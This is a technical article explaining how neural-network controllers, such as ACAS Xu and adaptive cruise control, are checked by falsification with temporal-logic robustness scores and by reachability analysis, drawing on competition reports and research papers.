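# Testing and Proving the Safety of Neural-Network Controllers: Falsification and Reachability Analysis

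## Neural-network controllers and the two ways to check them

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly sets what the machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes or which way an aircraft turns. A neural-network controller does this with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (weights). Engineers set the weights by training the network, on examples or in simulation, rather than by writing down a control law and justifying it. Nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the controller could steer the machine into danger, so people check it in two ways before they rely on it. In falsification, they run simulations and search for one that goes wrong. In verification, they try to prove that nothing can go wrong, most often by reachability analysis, which means computing a set that contains every state the machine could reach and showing that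 it contains no dangerous state.

Much of the research uses ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as its example. The original design looks up its advice in an enormous table of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version of the table that engineers had already thinned out by a factor of 180. It still took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. They trained a 2.4-megabyte neural network to reproduce the scores. The network takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous piece of advice. It returns a score for each of five actions: doing nothing, turning weakly left or right, and turning strongly left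 or right. The system advises the action with the best score. The paper proposed the network as a way to compress a prototype, and it was not in service at the time.

Adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a set speed but drops back when the car ahead slows down, is a more ordinary example. It is one of the shared problems at ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which research groups try their checking tools on the same systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration command ten times a second. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above a fixed distance plus the distance the following car would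 travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

At least one such controller has flown in space. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network entirely in simulation and uploaded it to the small satellite InnoCube. The network read 39 numbers once a second and set the torques of three reaction wheels to turn the satellite. A "safety cage" compared the telemetry with preset limits and would switch the network off if anything looked abnormal.

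### The feedback loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled. Its state x is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as positions, speeds and angles. The controller reads x and outputs a command u = N(x), where N is the network plus any conversion of units or coordinates at its input and output. The plant then moves to a new state P(x, u), the controller reads that state, and the cycle repeats. The time between two decisions is the control period, during which the controller holds its output constant (sample-and-hold). Most plants obey differential equations, dx/dt = f(x, u). For these plants, P(x, u) is the solution after one control period, starting from x with u held fixed.

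A plant and a network joined in this way form a neural-network control system. Starting from a state x₀, the loop produces a run of states x₁ = P(x₀, N(x₀)), x₂ = P(x₁, N(x₁)), and so on. In some systems, the run also depends on signals from outside the loop, such as the braking of the car ahead.

Inside the network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The commonest activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

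ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network made of ReLUs therefore computes a function made of linear pieces, with a bend wherever some neuron switches between zero and positive. Each piece is easy to analyse on its own, but Julian and colleagues note that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### One small plant and two controllers

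A system with a single number for its state is enough to show how both methods work. Let the plant be

x' = x + u,

where x' is the state one control period after x. The initial set, meaning all the starting states for which the requirement must hold, is the interval from -1 to 1. The requirement is that |x| must never exceed 2.

Controller A has two neurons:

u = -0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(-x).

The second term is zero when x is positive, and the first term is zero when x is negative. In both cases u = -0.5x, so x' = 0.5x.

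Controller B is controller A with a defect. Three more neurons add this to the output:

200 [ReLU(x - 0.79) - 2 ReLU(x - 0.80) + ReLU(x - 0.81)].

The bracket is zero up to 0.79, rises to 0.01 at 0.80, and returns to zero at 0.81. It stays at zero after that because the three terms cancel. Multiplying by 200 makes it a spike 2 high and 0.02 wide. At x = 0.80, controller A would output -0.4. Controller B outputs -0.4 + 2 = 1.6, and the plant jumps to 2.4. Outside the spike, the two controllers are the same function. The defect is artificial, but it is troublesome for the same reason real defects are, because it occupies very little of the space that has to be searched.

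### Some run, or no run

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define both tasks in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Verifying a model means proving that its run meets the requirement for every starting state in the initial set and every permitted input signal. Falsifying it means proving that the run violates the requirement for at least one such state and signal. The two claims to be proved are negations of each other, so exactly one is true of any given model.

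The two methods need very different evidence, though. Falsification needs only one failing run, such as the one where the state starts at 0.80 under controller B and goes to 2.4. A starting state and input signal whose run breaks the requirement are together called a counterexample. No number of successful runs can prove that the requirement always holds, because the initial set is a continuum and there are infinitely many untested starting states between any two tested ones. For example, testing controller B at -1, -0.75, -0.5 and so on up to 1 would give nine good runs, identical to those of controller A.

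*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about sampling in general, noting that full coverage may take a prohibitive, possibly infinite, number of samples. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes methods that avoid this problem by simulating a network at finitely many points and computing a bound on how far its output can stray within a small cell around each one. If the cells cover the whole input set, these bounds provide a proof. Computing them requires knowledge of the network's internals as well as the simulation results.

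Falsification needs only a simulator that accepts inputs and returns runs, even if its inner workings are hidden (a black box). To prove that no run fails, the analyst generally needs the equations of the plant and the weights of the network.

### Four possible outcomes

Someone who checks a controller by either method ends up with one of four results.

Tools usually steer the search by a robustness value, a number for how close a run came to failing. If the search finds a counterexample, it shows conclusively that the model can break the requirement, and anyone can replay it without trusting the tool that found it. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) explains that teams in ARCH-COMP's falsification category must submit their input signals, and a validator then checks that these break the requirement. A small doubt remains because simulators make rounding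 errors, so the team behind CORA, a reachability tool, recomputes any failing run with set-based methods before reporting a violation.

If the search finds no failures, that strictly proves nothing about whether the system is safe. Corso and colleagues say that confidence grows with more sampling, which is fair, but how much it should grow depends on how rare the failures are, which is usually unknown. For example, Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, already had counterexamples showing that the system was unsafe, and they tested whether random simulation would have revealed it. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and closed the gap, the average was 0.07. They ran a hundred such batches, so at least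 93 of them must have found none.

If the analysis returns "verified", every run from the initial set meets the requirement up to the time limit, including runs that nobody simulated. The verdict doesn't cover runs that start outside that set. VerticalCAS, another ARCH-COMP problem, is a collision avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. In the variant where the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA verified the system for initial vertical speeds of -19.5 and -22.5 feet per second but found violations at -25.5 and -28.5, using the same networks in all four cases.

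The last possible verdict is "unknown". Reachability tools compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set (exactly those states the system can be in at a given time) and usually larger than it. When the enclosure touches the unsafe region and no counterexample has been found, the system may really be unsafe or the enclosure may just be too large, and an engineer can't tell which from the verdict alone. This happened in 2026 with CORA on a spacecraft docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues report that the simulated runs looked stable while the computed set exploded over time. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan note that failing to find a proof is inconclusive, just as failing to find a counterexample is. An engineer can therefore try both and still not know whether the system is safe.

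### What "verified" guarantees

A method is sound if, whenever it answers "verified", the property holds for the model it was given. Soundness restricts only that answer, so a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. A method is complete if it always answers yes or no when given enough time.

Researchers treat unsound answers as much worse than missing ones. VNN-COMP, a separate competition for tools that analyse neural networks, gives 10 points for a correct answer, zero for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A method that is sound in theory can also become unsound when implemented, and Bak and Tran warn that floating-point arithmetic sometimes causes this in network verification tools.

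A proof applies only to the model it was given, which may differ from the original system. Bak and Tran prove a soundness theorem for their method, but the theorem concerns a modified ACAS Xu in which the state is rounded to a grid before it reaches the networks. When they restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the rounded system safe, but they say plainly that this does not make the original system safe. Immrax, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can't yet handle sample-and-hold, so its developers analyse each problem as if the network updated its command continuously. Its proofs may be valid, but they apply to a slightly different loop from the one that CORA analyses.

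### One pass through the network, or the whole loop

"Neural network verification" often means checking a single pass through a network rather than a control system that includes a plant. In VNN-COMP, a problem consists of a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output, and the tool has to establish whether every input that meets the first condition gives an output that meets the second. A well-known property of this kind for ACAS Xu requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

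In the closed loop, each output affects the next input. Bak and Tran found a run in which a correct decision does not prevent a near-collision, defined as a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation. When an intruder comes into range, the system immediately commands a turn, as it should, but the aircraft is flying too slowly to avoid the near-collision. Checking a property of a single pass through the network would not reveal this failure, which results from the combination of the advice, the aircraft's speed and the range at which the system activates.

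In another, more disturbing run, the intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the system commands a turn that takes the aircraft back into the intruder's way. Both cases arose even though the runs assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. With the right method, finding them usually took less than a minute, but for several years researchers had mostly used these networks to test single-pass verification.

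Single-pass analysis is still useful, since every reachability tool for the closed loop needs some way to bound the network's output. But closed-loop analysis must also model the physics of the plant and repeat the calculation for each control period. An enclosure that is slightly too large after one period becomes the input to the next, and over fifty or a hundred periods the excess can grow until the analysis can't prove anything.

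### From conventional controllers to neural ones

Before either method was applied to neural networks, engineers were using simulation-based search tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach on conventional controllers, including those for the artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically. Others had built reachability tools such as CORA and Flow* for systems of differential equations. ARCH-COMP added a category for neural-network controllers in 2019. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) lists three entrants, NNV, Sherlock and Verisig, on five problems. All three used reachability analysis and relied heavily on the older tools. NNV used CORA to analyse the plant, while Verisig rewrote the network as a set of differential equations and used Flow* to analyse the whole system. Sherlock produced results on four of the five problems and NNV on two. By 2026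 the category was in its eighth edition, with four tools and twelve problems. Two of those tools, CORA and JuliaReach, also competed that year on the problems with nonlinear dynamics in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). The falsification category, whose reports go back to 2017, drew eight tools in 2026. Most of its models contain no neural network, but Khandait and colleagues include a levitating magnet and a steam condenser that do.

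## Setting up the check: model, starting states and requirement

Before searching for a failure or proving that none exists, an analyst must specify the plant model, how often the controller acts, what disturbances may occur, where a run may start, how long it lasts and what counts as a failure. These choices get much less attention than the algorithms, but they determine what a proof or counterexample shows.

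### Adaptive cruise control, item by item

Sasaki and colleagues print the cruise control problem in full, so it makes a good specimen. The plant is two cars in a line. Its state is six numbers: a position, a speed and an acceleration for each car. A car doesn't take up a commanded acceleration c at once. Its actual acceleration a closes in on c with a lag of about half a second, and air drag, which grows with the speed v, takes a little off:

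da/dt = -2a + 2c - 0.0001v².

The network picks a new c for the following car every 0.1 seconds (the control period). The car ahead has c = -2 throughout, which represents its sudden braking. There are no other external inputs, so the starting state determines the whole run.

The initial set is a box. The car ahead starts at a position between 90 and 110, with a speed between 32 and 32.2. The following car starts between 10 and 11, with a speed between 30 and 30.2. Both accelerations start at zero. (The benchmark omits these units, but metres and seconds fit.) The requirement is that for 5 seconds, or 50 decisions of the network,

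gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × speed of the following car.

At the start, the gap is at least 79 and the required distance is at most 52.3, so every run begins with a large margin, arguably too large. Even a controller that always commands zero acceleration would pass. From the worst corner of the box, the equations give a gap of about 67 after 5 seconds, when the required distance is about 52. That controller would violate the requirement shortly before 7 seconds, with the car ahead still slowing down. All four tools in the 2026 competition produced valid proofs for this benchmark, but the requirement is easy to meet.

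The time limit therefore needs a justification. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analyses ACAS Xu encounters that end when the intruder leaves sensor range, set at 8,000 feet, and allows 20 seconds for this. The small system x' = x + u needs no limit under controller A, because every state between -1 and 1 is between -0.5 and 0.5 after one period, and the same argument applies to every later period.

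Initial sets deserve the same suspicion, because a result may cover only part of the set the benchmark specifies. CORA has a tick for CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, but with an asterisk because the team shrank the initial set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, leaving about 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach could not verify a quadrotor from the full initial set. It succeeded from a set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the volume, and the team sensibly left the official verdict at "unknown".

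Disturbances are harder to specify because they can change during a run. In the unicycle benchmark, which models a small steered vehicle, the acceleration has an error of up to 0.0001 in either direction. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, which covers fewer runs than letting it vary over time. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) takes the more cautious approach of letting an imaginary adversary choose the disturbance at every instant, within fixed bounds. In the falsification category, the search is often mainly over external signals. For example, the levitating magnet's controller has to follow a reference position that can jump to different values between 1 and 3 during a 40-second run.

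Finally, a real computer needs time to evaluate a network, so in Clavière and colleagues' model, a command computed from one sample takes effect only at the start of the next period. They still assume that the aircraft responds to a new command instantly, which they admit isn't quite realistic.

### Staying out of a region, or arriving in one

A safety requirement specifies a region that no run may enter. For cruise control, this unsafe region is every state in which the gap is too small. A reach requirement specifies a goal region that every run must enter within a time limit. The unicycle, for example, starts about 10 units from the origin and has 10 seconds to get close to it, nearly stationary and pointing the right way. Some problems combine the two requirements. In one navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle for 6 seconds and be in its goal region at the end.

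The distinction matters for proofs because enclosures are usually too large. To prove a safety requirement, the enclosure and the unsafe region must have no point in common, while a reach requirement needs the whole enclosure to fit inside the goal. Take controller A with the requirement that x be within 0.1 of zero after four periods. The true reachable set is the interval from -0.0625 to 0.0625, so the requirement holds. Suppose a tool computes an enclosure from -0.12 to 0.12. This proves that |x| doesn't exceed 2 at that moment, but it doesn't prove that x is within 0.1 of zero, because the enclosure doesn't rule out a run at 0.11. Partial overlap with the goal isn't enough, because it's possible that no run visits the overlapping part.

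The unicycle's runs enter the goal only at the last moment, so the JuliaReach team had to split the initial set into 21 boxes and evaluate the final enclosure at exactly 10 seconds rather than over the last short time interval. An analyst can also let different boxes reach the goal at different times, since a reach requirement requires only that each run arrive at some point before the limit.

The difference between avoiding an unsafe region and reaching a target is smaller for falsification. A search can stop a run as soon as the system enters an unsafe region, but to refute a reach requirement, it has to follow the run to the time limit and show that the system never reached the target.

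The requirement also needs a precise meaning for "never", either at every moment or only at sampled instants. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for computing the reachable states only at separate instants. Two aircraft approaching each other at more than 1,000 feet per second can pass through a 500-foot danger zone between samples, so proving safety only at the samples doesn't rule out a collision.

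### What each method needs access to

Falsification needs only a model that runs and lets the analyst read off every quantity in the requirement. Khandait and colleagues describe the target of their category as "executable models". Many of these are in Simulink, a program for building models as block diagrams, but a simulator built on a game engine works equally well.

Simulation can test a complete self-driving system without equations describing its software, which would be very hard to write. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran Apollo, a complete open-source self-driving system with its own perception networks, inside a photorealistic copy of a test track. The car turned right while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The search varied only when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how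 long they hesitated. The requirement was that the centres of the car and pedestrian stay more than 2.5 metres apart, because the front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre. About 2% of the 1,294 simulations violated this requirement.

Reachability analysis needs the plant's equations, the network's weights and a requirement that the tool can check on a whole set of states. Someone who has only a Simulink model must first extract equations from it. The ARCH-COMP organisers distribute plants as short MATLAB functions and networks as standard files, so teams can skip this step. However, the requirements still come as plain text, which each team must translate for its own tool.

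The shape of the requirement can also make verification harder. The cruise control condition compares a weighted sum of positions and speed with a constant, so its boundary is flat and easy to check. In the spacecraft docking problem, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft through square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary is curved. Sasaki and colleagues say this curve is why the benchmark remains unsolved, even though the plant and network are fairly simple. Falsification tools have less trouble with complicated requirements. They usually take them in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when, and evaluate them on one run at a time.

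*Case Study* (2019), by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, models a small racing car that steers through hallways using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface along many rays. The researchers had to simplify the model to get equations that a tool could handle. They fixed the throttle, and they set the car's sideways slip to zero because most tools didn't support the arctangent in the slip formula. Since the hallway had flat walls, they could write each LiDAR reading as the distance to a wall divided by the cosine of an angle. Even with these simplifications, the tool Verisig could handle only about 40 rays, while a full scan has 1,081.

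### Controllers that read camera images

Even this approach fails when the controller relies on a camera. No equation turns a car's position into the pixels its camera will record in that day's light and weather, so a reachability tool cannot compute the images that a set of states could produce.

The usual solution is to train another network that takes a state and returns an image, and to put it in the loop in place of the camera. This network and the controller then form a single network from state to command, and the ordinary tools apply. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. Earlier researchers had reduced the camera's images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce such images,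 and replaced it with a smaller network that imitates it. The smaller network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two inputs that account for everything else that might change the image.

Researchers disagree about those extra inputs. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue against them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Because the inputs have no physical meaning, an analyst has to allow them a wide range, and the tool then considers many images that no camera would produce. Their stand-in returns exactly one image per state. On a cart-and-pole task, this reduced the average width of the computed range of robustness values from 0.963 to 0.014. Runs with the stand-in differed from runs with the original camera by less than 1% of the state range on three simple tasks, and by 4.45% on a braking task.

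Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that using one image per state leaves out the variation that makes cameras difficult. They keep the extra inputs but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as lighting, so that its range describes actual conditions. This seems better for a car that has to drive in different kinds of weather, although the proofs require more computation.

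Akinwande and colleagues' results also show that a complete proof can be far removed from real driving. In their problem, a car must brake before an obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away and travelling at up to 30 metres per second. They divided these starting states into 10,000 cells. Using a GAN that an earlier group had trained, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failing runs in the other 3,464. But the GAN's images scored only 0.449 for structural similarity to the frames they were meant to reproduce, where 1 means identical. Those frames came from CARLA, a driving simulator, so the proof is about a rough imitation of a simulated camera. They acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the GAN and that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces.

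Lin and colleagues assume that the controller's estimate of its state is wrong by at most a fixed amount, and they check the worst case within that bound, without using images. A large enough bound will contain every error that occurs in practice, but it may also make the proof impossible, and someone still has to justify it. Errors in a new environment can also exceed the bound. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that its model of the perception errors still applies there. The result is a probability of safety with a stated level of confidence, which is weaker than a proof but easier to believe.

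### How a modelling choice can reverse the verdict

The single pendulum in the 2026 competition is a ball on a rod that a motor must bring towards upright. The network acts every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, moving away at up to 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 seconds to 1 second, the angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian.

CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach, another reachability tool, all verified this system under sample-and-hold. Immrax, which assumes that the network updates its command continuously, found that a pendulum starting from the largest angle and speed violates the requirement because it has not come inside the limit by 0.5 seconds. Both results are correct, because the two loops differ in whether a command can be up to 0.05 seconds old, and the margin is evidently thin enough for that difference to matter. It is surprising that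 the continuously updated loop is the one that fails, since faster updates usually improve control. The relevant version for an engineer is the one that matches the hardware, which for a digital controller is normally sample-and-hold.

Shortening the control period can also make safety harder to prove, even when it improves control. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that raising the frequency of the taxiing controller reduces the area that existing methods can verify, because each extra decision adds some error to the enclosure.

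The competition report contains a second apparent reversal in the attitude control problem, where a rotating body must stay out of an unsafe region for 3 seconds. The other three tools verified the problem, but the report gives conflicting results for immrax. Its table marks the problem as falsified, while the text describes it as verified. The closing discussion lists attitude control among the problems where continuous feedback can change the outcome, which fits the table. It is best not to rely on the immrax result until someone reruns the analysis.

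### From the model to the machine

A counterexample, like a proof, applies only to the model it came from. Suppose controller B runs on a real machine whose motor delivers only 70% of the commanded change. From x = 0.80, the state then goes to 0.80 + 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.92 rather than the model's 2.4, so the machine meets the requirement even though the model violates it.

The difference is that someone can test a counterexample on the real machine. Fremont and colleagues did this with a car and a pedestrian dummy. They ran two of their simulated failures four times each, and five of the eight runs were unsafe. In one, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy paused, and hit it, after the perception software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. They also made 15 runs of five tests that had been safe in simulation, and 14 were safe. The exception was a near miss at 1.94 metres,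 where the simulation had predicted 5.85 metres. The numbers are understandably small, since about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

A proof can't be replayed in the same way, because it covers infinitely many runs. Ivanov and colleagues could only drive their racing cars and count crashes. Some surfaces in the real hallway reflected the laser, and a reflected ray reads as though there were no wall. When they covered most of these surfaces, the controllers that Verisig had verified finished 64 of 70 runs without hitting a wall. The controllers it had failed to verify did about as well, finishing 45 of 50, so the result is better evidence for the LiDAR model than for the value of the proofs. With the surfaces uncovered, two of the verified controllers finished only 0 and 2 of 10 runs safely. Another controller with the same design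 and training method finished 8 of 10, although Verisig had run out of time before verifying it.

A proof could in principle carry over if we could bound how far the real runs stray from the modelled ones. Fremont and colleagues measured this gap by feeding the conditions of four track runs back into the simulator. They used the worst deviation in either position or timing as the distance, so a 1-metre error at one point and a 1-second delay both count as 1. The average distances were between 5 and 11, far too large to support a requirement about 2.5 metres. Some causes were mundane, such as a slight slope that the simulator may have handled imprecisely. Better simulators would narrow the gap, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) still lists the effect of simulation fidelity on safety claims among the field's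 open questions.

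## Searching for a counterexample

The search for a failing run needs a model, a set of starting states and a requirement. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) ran such a search on a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, to find out whether a malicious driver at the front could make the cars behind collide while staying out of the crash. Their tool picks a starting state and an input signal, simulates the run and scores it. An optimisation algorithm then uses the scores so far to pick the next input. The loop stops when a score falls below zero, meaning the run broke the requirement, or when it reaches the limit on simulations.

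Most falsification tools use this loop and differ mainly in how they pick the next input. Before the loop can start, the analyst has to write the requirement as a formula that gives a score and reduce the input signals to a short list of numbers.

### Scoring a run

The usual notation for requirements is signal temporal logic (STL). It starts from inequalities such as speed ≤ 120, joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators that say when they must hold. G[a,b] means "always between times a and b", and F[a,b] means "eventually, at some moment between a and b". One of the competition's models is a car with an automatic transmission, and its requirement AT1 is that the speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds:

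G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120).

A plain yes or no would give the search very little to go on, because a run that peaks at 60 and a run that peaks at 119 both pass. The robustness value ρ measures the margin instead. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the standard rules, which build the value of a long formula from the values of its parts:

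| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120, at time t | 120 - speed(t) |
| not φ | -ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ) over all times from a to b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ) over all times from a to b |

"Always" takes the minimum because a single violation breaks it, and "eventually" takes the maximum because it only has to hold at one moment. A positive result guarantees that the run meets the requirement, a negative result guarantees that it doesn't, and zero is inconclusive. For AT1, the result is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

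The same rules handle more complicated requirements. In the levitating magnet problem, the tolerance for the position error is 0.005 + β × reference, with β = 0.03 or 0.04. Whenever the error exceeds the tolerance, the magnet must come back within it in the next 2 seconds and then stay there for 1 second. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so the robustness value is

min over t of max( m(t), max over s of min over r of m(r) ),

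where m is the tolerance minus the error, t runs from 1 to 37 seconds, s from t to t + 2, and r from s to s + 1. Raising β from 0.03 to 0.04 widens the tolerance from 0.065 to 0.085 when the reference is 2, which makes the requirement easier to meet and counterexamples harder to find.

### AT1 as a search over ten numbers

An input signal has a value at every instant, which is too many for a search to choose separately. Tools therefore choose values at a few moments, called control points, and fill in the rest by a fixed rule. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses this method on AT1. The car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds. The throttle, between 0 and 100, has seven evenly spaced control points, and the brake, between 0 and 325, has three. Smooth curves connect the points, so each candidate input is a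 list of ten numbers.

One candidate has full throttle at the first three control points, zero throttle after that, and no braking. The car's highest speed in the first 20 seconds is 119.6, so the robustness value is about +0.4 and the run passes, although the car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards. Keeping the throttle at 100 throughout raises the highest speed to 120.2 and lowers the robustness value to about -0.2, so these ten numbers are a counterexample.

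The rule for filling in the input signal can matter more than the choice of search algorithm. The ARCH-COMP falsification category has two versions of most problems. In instance 1, teams choose the shape of the input signals, while instance 2 prescribes signals that stay constant between jumps. One requirement, AT51, is that the gearbox stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into it. The tool ConBO-LS used smooth curves in instance 1 and did not falsify AT51 in any of ten trials. In instance 2, it falsified AT51 in all ten, after 10 simulations on average.

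Control points also suit some inputs better than others. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that a search can choose a throttle signal freely but not a stream of sensor readings, because the readings depend on where the vehicle has gone. They instead vary the surroundings and use the simulator to produce the readings. Their method makes one local change to the surroundings at a time and updates only the affected part of the run. In tests on a car whose neural-network controller had to avoid obstacles, the method outperformed the alternatives they tried.

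### When one signal's units hide another's

The robustness value has a weakness that researchers call the scale problem. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the requirement that a car's speed must be above 20 km/h whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the rules give

max(4000 - rpm, speed - 20).

Suppose the engine is at 3,000 rpm and the car at 30 km/h. The value is max(1000, 10) = 1,000. If the search finds an input that slows the car to 10 km/h at the same engine speed, it has met one of the two conditions for a violation, but the value is still 1,000 because engine speeds are much larger numbers than car speeds. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes this worse, since the first term becomes 60,000.

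Zhang and colleagues argue that replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't solve the problem. Their method keeps the two numbers separate. It treats the parts of the formula like slot machines with unknown payouts, repeatedly choosing one part to work on and favouring the one that has recently shown the most progress relative to its own past values. Changing the units hardly affected the results.

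ForeSee, a competition tool from the same research group, scores some parts of the formula numerically and only checks whether the others are true or false, so it doesn't have to compare quantities in different units. It uses a tree search to decide which parts to score and in what order, and a numerical optimiser for the rest of the search. This helps most when a requirement mixes signals of very different sizes, although the gain can be modest. AT6a requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. In instance 2, ForeSee took 108 simulations on average to falsify this requirement, compared with 157 for random search.

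### How tools choose the next input

Uniform random search ignores all earlier results. It needs no tuning, can run on many computers at once, and works well when failures are common. It does badly on AT1, where even the most extreme input breaks the limit by only 0.2. Several control points must all be close to the ends of their ranges. If six of them each had to fall in the best tenth of its range, only one random input in a million would qualify.

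Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current input and keeps it if the robustness value falls. To avoid getting stuck in a local minimum, it sometimes keeps a change that raises the value, but less often as the search goes on. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a set of inputs from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest robustness values. Both methods often need hundreds of simulations, so they suit models that run quickly.

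When simulations are slow, it is worth spending more computation on choosing each input. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts the robustness value of untried inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. The tool then simulates an input whose predicted value is low or very uncertain. Elimelech and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind such models are often chosen for ease of computation, and that performance can drop sharply on composite requirements. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) note in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that the method also scales poorly as the number of control points grows.

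Kötz and colleagues' tool models how the system moves, rather than just how each input scores, by training a neural network to reproduce the system's rates of change. It converts the network into an explicit formula and uses a standard solver to compute an input that would break the requirement according to that formula. Because this surrogate model is only approximate, the tool then runs the input on the original system. If the system meets the requirement, the tool uses data from the run to train the next surrogate. On the 2024 competition problems, it needed orders of magnitude fewer runs of the original system than methods that don't model the system's dynamics.

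ARIsTEO uses simpler surrogates and is meant for models that take hours to simulate once. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes two other kinds of surrogate. One is a neural network, which can be searched with algorithms developed to fool other networks. The other is a decision tree, and an engineer can read the input ranges it associates with failure directly from the tree.

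FalCAuN learns a surrogate with finitely many states. It allows only a few input values, such as 0, 50 or 100 for the throttle, and builds a table of which output follows each sequence of inputs. It can then check the table exhaustively and reuse it for other requirements on the same model, which is efficient when there are many. But it ignores some of what happens between samples, so the competition's validator rejected some of its counterexamples.

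#### Building the run piece by piece

The methods so far choose a complete input before the simulation starts, but a search can also choose the input piece by piece during the run. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) divides the throttle and brake signals into segments and searches a tree in which each branch is a choice for the next segment. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learning program picks the next input value at every step, observes the resulting state and receives a reward.

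Piecewise methods suit plants with inputs that an outside party can change throughout the run, such as the braking of a car ahead. Elimelech and colleagues add that methods which grow a tree of partial runs work for requirements to avoid a region but not for requirements to reach one.

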